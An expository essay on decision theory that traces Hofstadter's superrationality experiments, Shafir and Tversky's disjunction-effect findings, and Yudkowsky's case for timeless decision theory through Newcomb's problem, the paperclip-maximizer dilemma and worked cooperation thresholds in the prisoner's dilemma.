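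### Hofstadter's game with his friends

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends. He sent each of them a letter asking for a single choice, C or D, which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* supplied the prize money. The dollar payoffs matched the table used here, except that mutual defection paid 1 instead of 2. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told them that they were all about equally bright, that they should try to make as much money as possible for themselves, and that they mustn't consult anyone. They were to telephone their answers and reasons the day the letter arrived.

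Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Sidney Nagel lay awake trying to justify cooperating, but defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, who had run the computer tournament, saw no reason to cooperate in a single game. The cooperators whom Hofstadter quotes didn't use his argument either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would sooner be swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than be the swindler selling it.

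Scott Buresh came closest to reasoning from symmetry. He assumed that everyone was going through the same mental process, and noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. From this he estimated that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that he would earn more by defecting, and defected. He had used his own inclinations to predict the others' choices, but treated that prediction as fixed when he made his own. Hofstadter thought this was a mistake, though a causal decision theorist would say that Buresh did everything correctly.

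The game wasn't a fair test of superrationality. Hofstadter later wished he had included a paragraph telling the players that they were all very rational, that they should use reasoning alone, and that everyone had received the same instruction. Without it, they had little basis for common knowledge of rationality. The result does show how far clever friends can be from satisfying step 4, since in 84 of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty players, one player cooperated and the other defected.

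Hofstadter also used a looser argument that doesn't require perfect reasoners. When seven friends had answered and five had defected, he could extrapolate to a final count of about fourteen defections and six cooperations, much as television networks predict elections from early returns. In a later column he wrote that "to sample yourself is to sample the field", meaning that your own choice is also a sample of how people choose.

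But a sample of one is weak evidence. Suppose you have no idea what proportion of people cooperate and consider every proportion equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, seeing one person cooperate should raise your estimate that the next will cooperate from a half to two thirds, and seeing one person defect should lower it to a third. If your own choice counts as the observation, the expected payoff with the numbers used here is 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so even a follower of EDT should defect. Cooperating would have the higher expected payoff only if you thought from the start that people were likely to be nearly unanimous, without knowing which choice they favored.

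The June column ended with a lottery that let readers apply the argument. They could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard, but the prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter estimated that about 10,000 people had thought seriously about it. If each of them had rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and entered once if a chosen number came up, he would have received one or two postcards. Instead, he received over 2,000. Of these, 1,133 asked for a single entry, and fourteen asked for a googolplex of entries, which reduced the prize to practically nothing. The column had explained the superrational solution to a very similar problem, so ignorance of the argument can't fully explain these replies.

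### Cooperation when the other player's move is unknown

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported a more controlled experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Eighty Princeton students played a series of computer games, including some prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. Sometimes a student learned the opponent's choice before making her own. Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

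If the students had considered each possibility in turn, the last figure should have fallen between the other two. Binmore's step from defecting in both known cases to defecting in the unknown one relies on the sure-thing principle, which many of the students violated. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people often fail to think through each branch of a decision under uncertainty, and they interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

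The pattern is also what one would expect from the symmetry argument. The players are in the same situation while neither knows the other's move. Once you have learned hers and she hasn't learned yours, your situations differ, and your own choice gives you no further evidence about hers. Some of the students may have been reasoning this way, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they believed about others' acts and found the same effect in an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma. She also found it in a game with a unique equilibrium that was not a dilemma. At least some of the effect therefore seems to come from a general difficulty in reasoning about unknown acts.

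Experiments like these can show which arguments persuade people and how closely their choices match. The second finding matters to a follower of EDT, who needs to estimate how likely a real opponent is to choose as she does. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, points out that people cooperate more than strict rationality permits, and argues that the orthodox conception of rationality is inadequate. This is a reasonable criticism of a theory meant to predict behaviour. It is a much weaker criticism of a theory of what people ought to do, because people who depart from such a theory may be making a mistake. The students may also have cared about fairness or their opponents' winnings, in which case they may not have been playing a prisoner's dilemma.

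The same caution applies to results that favour the orthodox side. Fourteen defections among Hofstadter's friends don't show that defection is rational, since many people can make the same mistake. A researcher also couldn't test premise 3 by recruiting only perfectly rational players, because the two sides disagree about whether someone who cooperates is perfectly rational.

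## Why Yudkowsky wanted a new decision theory

Shafir and Tversky's students may have cooperated because they cared about fairness. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky described a game in which most people's sense of fairness would favour defecting. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a substance called S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximizer, an intelligence from another universe that cares only about how many paperclips exist there. It feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal. Humanity has never dealt with it before and never will again, and can't bribe or threaten it with paperclips in this universe because it doesn't care about them. Each side gets one chance to seize more of S for itself, but doing so destroys some of the supply.

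| | The maximizer cooperates | The maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the maximizer does, humanity saves a billion more people by defecting, and the maximizer gets two fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky chose the numbers to make readers indignant at trading a billion lives for a couple of paperclips. Even someone who would hate to betray an accomplice will probably want to defect against the maximizer. But if both sides defect rather than cooperate, one billion people survive instead of two billion, and the maximizer gets one paperclip instead of two. Anyone who still wants to cooperate therefore needs a reason other than sympathy for the other player.

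The post ends by asking the reader a question, and many commenters answered that humanity should defect. Yudkowsky remarked that he hadn't said he would defect. In a later discussion of a hundred-round version of the game, he said he would cooperate with the maximizer "if I think it will one-box on Newcomb's Problem with myself as Omega", Omega being his name for the predictor in that problem. He would follow the same rule in every round, though he might switch to TIT FOR TAT if the maximizer didn't behave as he expected.

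Suppose Yudkowsky has already predicted the maximizer's choice and either filled the opaque box or left it empty. If the maximizer takes both boxes, it is treating his prediction as settled, and in the dilemma it would presumably treat his move as settled too and defect. If it takes only the opaque box, it gives up a sure gain because he will probably have predicted that choice. Lewis showed that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, so a maximizer that takes only the opaque box should also cooperate, provided it thinks that Yudkowsky's move depends on its own in the same way. The condition doesn't require the maximizer to be kind, but it does require Yudkowsky to know a good deal about how an alien intelligence makes decisions, and the story gives him no obvious way to find out.

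### Rationality as winning

Yudkowsky had set out his motives seven months earlier, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (January 2008). He already had a theory but had shelved it because he wrote long papers so slowly, and he said he would probably return to it only if someone accepted it as a PhD thesis. He admitted the post was not a conclusive criticism of CDT.

Yudkowsky's basic principle was that "Rational agents should WIN." Winning means getting what you value, which may include other people's happiness or the state of the world in a million years. He wanted to begin with the people who leave Newcomb's problem with the most money, work out what kind of agent tends to do well, and use the answer to decide what is reasonable. Philosophers usually begin with an idea of what is reasonable and then ask how well reasonable people do. Yudkowsky thought two-boxers were attached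 to a "ritual of cognition", a way of reasoning they kept even when it predictably left them poorer.

Yudkowsky tried to loosen this attachment by raising the stakes. Suppose your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. Would you still take both boxes, knowing that people who do nearly always find the opaque one empty? Many two-boxers might hesitate, and Yudkowsky suggests that they would then be paying more attention to the result and less to their prior notions of rationality. But people reason badly when frightened, and a causal theorist can insist that taking both boxes gives the child her best chance whatever the opaque box contains.

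EDT already justifies taking one box, but Yudkowsky rejected it because of problems like one in which scientists discover a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die and 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum chewers die more often overall because so many of them have the gene. Yudkowsky would chew gum, since avoiding it cannot remove the gene, but EDT seems to advise against it because choosing to chew is evidence of having the gene. Some defenders of EDT argue that it would recommend chewing, though Yudkowsky notes that these defenders also think it would recommend taking both boxes.

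Yudkowsky also can't judge a choice only by how well the people who make it do. In the gum example, people who avoid gum live longer on average, but he doesn't think they are choosing more wisely. He needed a way to distinguish their advantage from the one-boxers', and he began by asking what an agent would want to commit to in advance. Before the prediction is made, even a causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box, but she would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum.

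He invented another case to apply the same test to EDT. You take part in a trial that randomly gives you one of two sodas. One causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the soda that causes the chocolate craving will later receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. Once you have drunk your soda, chocolate ice cream is worth $900,000 under EDT and vanilla is worth $101,000. But if you could bind yourself to a flavour before the trial, your choice would be no evidence of which soda you were going to get. Chocolate would then be worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000. An evidential agent would therefore like to bind herself to vanilla beforehand, but if she can't, she will eat chocolate.

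Yudkowsky tried this problem and Newcomb's on four friends who had never heard of either. All four settled on vanilla, and three of them also took one box, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends. He acknowledged that the sample was very small. People can also like both answers without having a consistent principle that leads to them, so he still had to find one.

### Envying another person's choice

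Yudkowsky also thought that an agent shouldn't have to regret being rational. His example comes from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in which Rachel takes the thousand dollars and Irene refuses it and becomes rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses it. Rachel admits she does, but maintains that she chose correctly, because she knew she was the type who takes the money and so a thousand dollars was the most she could get. Joyce says she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

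Yudkowsky agreed that you can sensibly envy someone's genes or cheerful disposition. But Rachel envies Irene only for a choice that Rachel could have made too, so his advice was "Just do the act you envy." She doesn't need any other quality of Irene's, because anyone who refuses the thousand will probably get the million, whatever her reasons.

Joyce's defence works if Rachel's type is a fact she has discovered about herself, like having the gene. It is less convincing if she is still making up her mind, because her type in this problem is just how she will choose. Until she knows what she'll do, she doesn't know that a thousand dollars is the most she can get. A causal theorist can reply that whether the money is in the account doesn't depend on what Rachel knows.

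Regret by itself isn't a reliable sign of a mistake. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) describes a case in which you may take one of two opaque boxes. A predictor has put a thousand dollars in the box she thinks you won't take, and she is right somewhat more than half the time. As soon as you choose, you have reason to think the money is in the other box. You will regret either choice, so a rule against all such regret would forbid both options.

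Yudkowsky's principle still holds in this case if one reads it narrowly. Suppose the predictor is equally good at predicting either choice. When you take the first box, you wish you had taken the second, but people who take the second do no better on average than you do, so you have nobody to envy. Rachel does have people to envy, because those who make the other choice reliably end up a thousand times richer.

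### Agents that would rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky drew a further argument from his work on AI. A program with access to its own source code can commit itself very easily. Suppose that an AI following CDT expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week. If it leaves its code alone, the predictor will leave the opaque box empty and the AI will get $1,000. If it adds an exception that makes it take only the opaque box, the predictor will fill that box and the AI will get $1,000,000. Changing the code causes the better outcome, so CDT itself recommends the change.

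Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it would wish for a different one. The definition also covers a human two-boxer who wishes she were a one-boxer. An agent could be consistent if it valued CDT for its own sake more than any sum of money, but Yudkowsky considers this kind of consistency trivial.

Yudkowsky doesn't think reflective inconsistency is always a fault. Suppose a superintelligence that can read your thoughts orders you to choose between two boxes by picking the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. It will kill your daughter if you choose for any other reason, including a wish to save her. If you could rewrite your own mind to choose alphabetically, you would be wise to do so, but this doesn't make alphabetical order a good basis for decisions. He therefore had to explain why Newcomb's problem is a fairer test than this one.

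The argument from self-modification also depends on timing. A causal agent who first thinks about the problem after the predictor has left sees no point in rewriting herself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a black hole is heading for Earth, and a man must choose between the boxes on humanity's behalf. The opaque box may contain a device that would save everyone. He agrees that he should have changed his way of deciding before the prediction, but thinks it is too late now, so he takes both boxes. Yudkowsky considers this a blind spot, but it means that CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer only for the sake of predictions that the change can influence.

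### The cost of committing in advance

Yudkowsky uses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen (1985) to show what a player may lose when she cannot rely on her own later choices. Row moves before Column, and each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays No-D** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done, getting 4 instead of 3 after No-D and 2 instead of 1 after D. Row can work this out, so she expects U and plays D, which gives her 2 instead of 1. Each gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome in which Row gets 4 and Column gets 3.

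This resembles mutual defection, but Row does not want to exploit anybody. If she expected Column to play No-U, she would play No-D and get 4 instead of 3. If *r* is the probability that Column plays No-U, No-D is worth 1 + 3*r* to her and D is worth 2 + *r*, so she would play No-D whenever *r* is above a half. McClennen therefore blames Column's disposition for Column's poor result.

Column could do better by arranging in advance for something to prevent her from playing U. If this reduces her payoff by 0.2, she ends up with 2.8 instead of 2. But if Row could trust her without any such device, she would get the full 3. McClennen concludes that it is better to be resolute, meaning able to stick to a plan, than to spend resources on restraining your later self. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better still to have a decision procedure that gives the same answer early or late, which would make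 resolve unnecessary.

A causal theorist can reply that Column's case differs from that of Ulysses, who made his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted. Column's preferences stay the same throughout. She commits herself in order to influence Row, which works only if Row finds out. If she makes a silent resolution and Row plays D anyway, she gets 1, her worst result.

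Yudkowsky largely accepts this point about McClennen's game, since its rules don't give Row the ability to foresee a decision that Column makes at the last moment, but Newcomb's predictor can foresee such a decision. Someone who binds herself to take one box and someone who decides to do so on the spot will both probably find a million dollars, so paying for the binding would be a waste. A causal theorist would say that the first person causes the box to be full, while the second only benefits from its being full. Yudkowsky answers that people make decisions for the sake of outcomes, and these two people get the same outcome.

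The prisoner's dilemma can be like either game. Suppose two causal agents sit in separate rooms and neither can learn anything about how the other decides. If one secretly turns herself into a cooperator, the change has no effect on the other player, and she expects to lose 2. This is true even if they started out as identical programs. The argument from self-modification therefore gives causal agents a reason to become cooperators only when the other player can detect the change and respond to it.

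### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped develop CDT, considered the "why aren't you rich?" argument in 1978. Yudkowsky quotes their conclusion that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, one-boxers are rich for the same sort of reason as someone who wins a prize for believing that the sky is green.

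Gibbard and Harper supported their answer with a variation in which you see what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the other thousand dollars. Of a million people who have played, 10,000 found a million dollars in the first box, and all but a hundred of them left the thousand behind. Those who left it explain that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of person who took it. Under both CDT and EDT, you should take the thousand, because you already know that you have the million. Gibbard and Harper thought refusing was absurd and concluded that something must be wrong with an argument for it.

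Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that they found absurd. Anyone who could choose a disposition before playing would choose to leave the thousand dollars, because people who would take it almost never see a full box. He also objects to their method, because someone who rejects a new theory whenever its advice looks foolish by the standards of their present theory will never change their mind. This is a reasonable warning, but it can't show that the advice is good. Yudkowsky still has to persuade a player who sees the full box not to take the extra thousand along with her million.

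The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks she should take it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he objects to judging how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how well it serves the people who have it. He considers the dominance argument for two-boxing decisive, even though most two-boxers leave with only $1,000. Schwarz accepts that you should commit yourself to one box before the prediction if you can, but he describes this as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer makes a decision. If so, the benefits of committing show that the decision to commit was rational, but they don't settle what someone who hasn't committed herself should do.

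### Rewarding the decision itself

Yudkowsky answers the charge of rewarding irrationality by arguing that the predictor responds only to what people choose, however they reason. The superintelligence in the alphabet example rewards a particular method of choosing, so someone who picks the same box for another reason is not rewarded. Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone who will take it alone, whether she follows EDT, chooses alphabetically or just likes opaque boxes. A causal theorist could have the million too if she decided to take only that box.

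Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if an agent's payoff depends on nothing about her except what she decides, or would be predicted to decide, in choices she actually faces. The payoff may also depend on chance, so the predictor can make mistakes. Newcomb's problem qualifies, although Nozick's original version didn't quite, because his predictor left the box empty if it expected someone to decide by tossing a coin. The gum problem doesn't qualify, since a person's prospects depend on her genes as well as her choice. This gives Yudkowsky the distinction he needed, because gum avoiders live longer because of something other than their decision.

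CDT does as well as any theory on a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls "action-determined". In these, an agent's choices affect her payoff only through her actions, not through predictions of her choices. To show what would succeed on the wider class, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out the average outcome for people who make each decision and chooses the decision with the best average. One-boxers do better on average in Newcomb's problem, so Gloria takes one box without having to believe that taking it affects its contents. She can handle only problems whose rules she fully knows. Yudkowsky designed TDT to agree with her on those problems and to cover other cases as well.

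Yudkowsky uses a case from Derek Parfit to argue that people can be rewarded for their dispositions even without a philosopher's predictor. Your car breaks down in the desert at night. A passing driver could take you home, and you promise to reward him when you get there. But you can't lie convincingly, and you never do anything that will leave you worse off. The driver can tell that you would have no reason to pay once you were home, so he leaves you behind.

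In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100, so a selfish driver should stop if he thinks you are more than 20% likely to pay. He cares only about getting his money, not about whether you are rational or irrational. Real drivers read faces imperfectly, and some honest people blush more than others, so the case isn't strictly decision-determined. But Yudkowsky thinks CDT miscalculates the value of an act whenever other people can predict it even slightly better than chance.

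But a slight miscalculation need not change what you should do. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, a faint blush won't tie the other player's choice to yours closely enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

Yudkowsky claims to have shown that CDT's followers will wish they decided as Gloria does if they expect to face decision-determined problems and don't value CDT for its own sake. He acknowledges that he hasn't proved CDT irrational. A causal theorist can accept his claim and still say that only action-determined problems fairly test how well someone chooses. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, argue that appealing to winning gives very little guidance in choosing between decision theories. That seems right when the two sides disagree about what counts as doing as well as you can.

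Which agents win in the prisoner's dilemma depends on whom they are playing. Defectors do better than cooperators against someone who always defects or always cooperates. Cooperators do better only against players who reliably cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Gloria would cooperate with such a player and defect against the other two kinds, even if none of them cared about her welfare.

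## How timeless decision theory reaches mutual cooperation

Gloria could find the best decision only in problems whose rules she fully knew. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that would make the same decisions as she did in those problems and also work from an agent's ordinary, incomplete beliefs. He built it from causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect.

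A causal diagram represents things as nodes, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In one standard example, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether the sidewalk is slippery. The diagram also shows that once you know the sidewalk is wet, the season gives you no further information about how slippery it is.

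Pearl's method treats seeing and doing differently. A wet sidewalk is some evidence of rain, unless you emptied a bucket over it yourself. To represent the bucket, Pearl deletes the arrows that lead into the "wet" node, sets the node to "wet" and recalculates everything that depends on it. A causal decision theorist treats her own act the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, no arrow runs from her act to the other player's, so her choice doesn't change the probability that the other player cooperates, and she defects.

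TDT keeps the method of cutting arrows and setting a node, but applies it to a different node.

### Two calculators

Suppose a factory makes two calculators and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune, where each will multiply 678 by 987. You inspect them transistor by transistor and conclude that both will work. You don't do the multiplication, but a reliable friend tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Both calculators will display the answer at five o'clock on Tuesday, and they are too far apart for a signal to travel between them in time.

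You would probably give each answer a probability of one half, and you would be sure that the two screens would match. An ordinary causal diagram can't represent this combination of beliefs. The calculators have a common cause in the factory, but you already know everything relevant about what the factory produced. In the diagram, your remaining uncertainty about one screen must therefore be independent of your uncertainty about the other. This implies a probability of one quarter that the Mongolia screen shows 669,186 while the Neptune screen shows 669,168. Anyone who believed that would pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if it happened, and would lose the ten cents.

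When two physical events are correlated through a common cause, observing that cause removes the correlation. Suppose you roll a die, write the number on two slips of paper and send one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. The person at each end rolls another die and adds the two numbers. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slip must be at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. But if you already know the number on the slips, learning one total doesn't help you predict the other, because only the two separate rolls are still unknown. With the calculators, you already know all the relevant physical facts, but their results are still correlated because you don't know the answer to the arithmetic.

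Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the abstract computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. You can't observe this node, but you can infer its value by looking at either screen, using a pocket calculator or working it out on paper. If the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, you conclude that this is the product and that the calculator on Neptune shows it too. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary that Yudkowsky posted online in 2009, adds a case with three slightly unreliable calculators. If two of them show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, you would treat all three results as evidence about the correct answer and probably accept 56,088.

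The new node stands for something that the person drawing the diagram doesn't know. It behaves like a hidden common cause, though a product doesn't physically affect a screen on Neptune. Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that computations exist in a Platonic realm.

Yudkowsky uses two gambles to argue that it makes sense to assign a probability to the value of 678 × 987, though some statisticians would object that the product has only one value. In the first gamble, someone shoots you if the answer is 669,186. In the second, someone shoots you unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication will choose the first, which means acting as if its chance of death is below 15/16. A perfect reasoner would already know the product and wouldn't need probabilities for it, but no real agent has enough computing power to see every consequence of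 what it knows.

Yudkowsky uses "computation" to mean an algorithm with all its inputs filled in. For example, "multiply by 987" is an algorithm whose answer depends on its input, and applying it to 678 is a computation that always gives the same answer. The distinction matters in the prisoner's dilemma because two players could use the same algorithm on different information and reach different decisions.

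### The agent's own decision as a node

The other change is to model the agent's own decision as the result of a computation. Medical researchers already take into account that people's decisions have causes. They assign patients to treatments with a coin toss or a pseudo-random program because their own choices might depend on other facts about the patients and bias the comparison.

To show where the new node matters, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At seven in the morning, a predictor copies Andy and his surroundings. It lets the copy play Newcomb's problem and puts the million dollars in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At eight, Andy makes his own choice. As with the calculators, an observer who knew every detail of Andy's state at seven, but hadn't worked out what he would do, would still expect the two choices to match. Her diagram therefore needs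 a node for the result of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand games of Newcomb's problem. Whenever a player takes only the opaque box, Bob correctly expects it to be full. But on his own turn, he removes the arrows leading into his choice from his causal diagram and treats the contents of the box as unrelated to that choice. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case, since a diagram that predicts everyone else's results should also be the right one for him.

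The timeless procedure uses the observer's diagram from the inside. The agent sets the node for its own decision computation to each possible output in turn, works out the expected utility of what would follow, and returns the best output. In notation like that of the earlier formulas, where *N* is the result of the agent's decision computation and the *O* are the possible outcomes, the rule is:

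TDT value of *A* = Σ P(*N* = *A* > *O*) × *U*(*O*)

CDT's formula looks much the same, but its "if" refers to a single physical act, while TDT's refers to the result of a computation that may run in several places. If Andy sets the node to "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills that box and Andy gets $1,000,000. If he sets it to "two boxes", he gets $1,000. He therefore takes one box.

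The computation making this comparison assumes one of its own two possible outputs, traces the consequences, and then does the same for the other. This looks circular, but the computation can finish because it doesn't have to run itself to discover its output. The agent has an output only after it has compared the two.

A fixed computation has only one result, so all but one of the worlds that a timeless agent considers are logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that the agent doesn't yet know which ones. He thinks Bob's position is worse. When Bob imagines taking one box and finding it empty although the simulation was perfect, he imagines the same computation giving two different results, which he already knows can't happen.

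The procedure also suggests an answer to the objection about long division. Payoffs are inputs to a decision, unlike prizes in long division. An agent that ranks its options by payoff might reach a different result if the payoffs were different, so before settling on an output, it can sensibly ask which one would have the higher payoff.

### The 2010 manuscript and the dilemma

In the long abstract of the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky promises a review of the prisoner's dilemma, but none of the thirteen section titles includes the term, and the first twelve sections refer to the dilemma only in passing. In the twelfth section, "The Timeless Decision Procedure", he describes the rule in words and applies it to Andy. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wanted to add some extra steps first. He says these are related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which requires that an act still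 look best once you suppose that you have finally decided on it.

The procedure from section twelve is enough for the simplest version of the dilemma, in which the other player takes the place of Andy's copy and both of you run the same decision computation. One node then has arrows to both your act and hers. If you set it to "cooperate", both of you cooperate and you get 3, and if you set it to "defect", both of you defect and you get 2. The computation therefore outputs "cooperate" in both rooms.

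No setting of the node produces the unequal payoffs of 5 and 0. Davis had excluded these outcomes because he thought that reason prescribes the same act to everyone in the same situation. TDT excludes them because they would require one computation to have two results. This argument doesn't depend on his claim about reason, but it does require the two players to be running the same computation.

Taken literally, that condition would almost never hold, if only because you want your payoff and she wants hers. Yudkowsky addresses this problem in a version of the chewing-gum case, where Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum and Norman asks whether Norman should. If each says "I" instead, they are asking the same question, and for agents who reason precisely enough, the two answers might provably agree.

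Other differences may not matter either. If Andy's room had green walls and the copy's had blue ones, you would still expect them to choose alike, unless Andy knew that green marked the real room. The two players also needn't reach their choices by the same steps. As a schoolboy, Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time, and his answer had to match that of anyone who added them one by one correctly. If two computations provably give the same output, Yudkowsky is willing to represent both with a single node.

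The paperclip maximizer is a harder case because it and humanity want different things and presumably think in very different ways. Arguably, their outputs must still agree if both apply TDT to the same table of payoffs and nothing else affects either output. But other inputs could matter, such as humanity's doubts about whether an alien intelligence uses TDT, and then it is no longer obvious that the two sides are doing the same calculation.

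### When the other player might be different

Yudkowsky allows an agent to be unsure which computation someone runs. He adds a further node to the diagram that determines which of several computations controls that person's act. In the prisoner's dilemma, let *g* be the probability that the other player runs your computation. If she doesn't, suppose that she cooperates with some fixed probability *q* whatever your computation outputs. The two outputs then have these values:

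Cooperating: 3*g* + 3*q*(1 − *g*)

Defecting: 2*g* + (3*q* + 2)(1 − *g*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives *g* − 2(1 − *g*), or 3*g* − 2. Cooperating is better when *g* is above two thirds, whatever the value of *q*.

| Chance she runs your computation (*g*) | Chance she cooperates otherwise (*q*) | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
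| 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

If she runs your computation, you gain 1 by cooperating, the difference between 3 and 2. If she doesn't, you lose 2 by cooperating, whether she cooperates or defects. With *g* at 0.8, you should therefore cooperate even if everyone who thinks differently from you defects. In other versions of the game, defecting might gain you more against a cooperator than against a defector, and the threshold would then depend on *q*.

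The causal theorist's calculation led to the same figure. Cooperation was better only if the other player's probability of cooperating was higher by more than two thirds if you cooperated than if you defected. Here she cooperates with probability *g* + *q*(1 − *g*) if your output is "cooperate" and *q*(1 − *g*) if it is "defect", where *g* is the probability that she runs your computation and *q* is the probability that she cooperates if she doesn't. The difference is *g*. EDT's threshold of five sixths is also consistent with this result. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect when she doesn't run your computation, she matches your choice with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)/2, which is five sixths when *g* is two thirds.

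So the threshold for cooperating is no lower under TDT than under EDT. The theories can still give different answers for particular opponents, because TDT counts only what follows from the output of the agent's computation. Suppose you and a stranger each cooperate 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons. You will make the same choice in about nine games out of ten, but *g* is zero, so you should defect under TDT. For *g* to reach two thirds, you need a reason to think that her decision and yours come from the same calculation, and a good record of matching choices may not provide one.

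The other player might instead be a predictor who tries to guess your decision but runs no computation resembling yours. Yudkowsky represents this with an arrow from the node for your computation to her prediction. If we assume that she does whatever she predicts you will do, and that she is equally reliable whichever act you choose, then you should cooperate only if her reliability is above five sixths. The threshold is the same under EDT. He describes his reasons for the arrow's direction as somewhat ad hoc, and suspects that causal diagrams aren't well suited to uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies a second and the second implies a third, someone who knows the first already has a proof of the third, whereas knowing the first event in a chain of physical causes can leave you unsure about the last.

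In a discussion below *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considers whether a player could profit by belonging to a small group whose members think alike but differently from everyone else. For such a player *g* is low, so she has less to lose by defecting. But she can't join the group on purpose. If she decides to reason in an unusual way so that she can defect safely, others who started out reasoning like her will have the same idea, and they will all still make the same decision.

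### Why TDT defects against an unconditional cooperator

Suppose you know that the other player will cooperate whatever you do, perhaps because she has taken a vow or has never heard of game theory. Then no arrow runs from the node for your computation to her act. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives you 3 and setting it to "defect" gives you 5, so TDT defects.

A timeless agent defects against a player who has vowed to cooperate no matter what. This may seem ungrateful, but TDT has no rule that tells an agent to repay kindness or to prefer fair outcomes. The agent cooperates with its twin because the twin would defect if it did, whereas a player bound by the vow would cooperate either way. An agent that is sure the other player will cooperate therefore has a reason to cooperate only if she would have defected had its computation output "defect".

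A commenter on the post used this feature to argue that TDT can lose to CDT. In the commenter's example, Omega has built some TDT programs that can't modify themselves. It asks you to submit a program, which the TDT programs can inspect before play begins. Each TDT program then has an even chance of playing against another TDT program or yours, and doesn't know which it is facing. A player gets 6 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

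If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. Omega's programs have an expected payoff of 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate and your program gets 6. A TDT program would get only 5. Even a follower of TDT should apparently submit a CDT program, which suggests that TDT fails Yudkowsky's own test of reflective consistency.

The objection depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and the same even chance, Omega's programs can expect 1.5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so they defect. A CDT program then gets 2, where a TDT program would have got 3. But the objection holds again if more than two thirds of the possible opponents use TDT. At three quarters, the TDT programs can expect 2.25 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Because they can't tell one opponent from another, they cooperate with the single CDT program too, and it gets 5.

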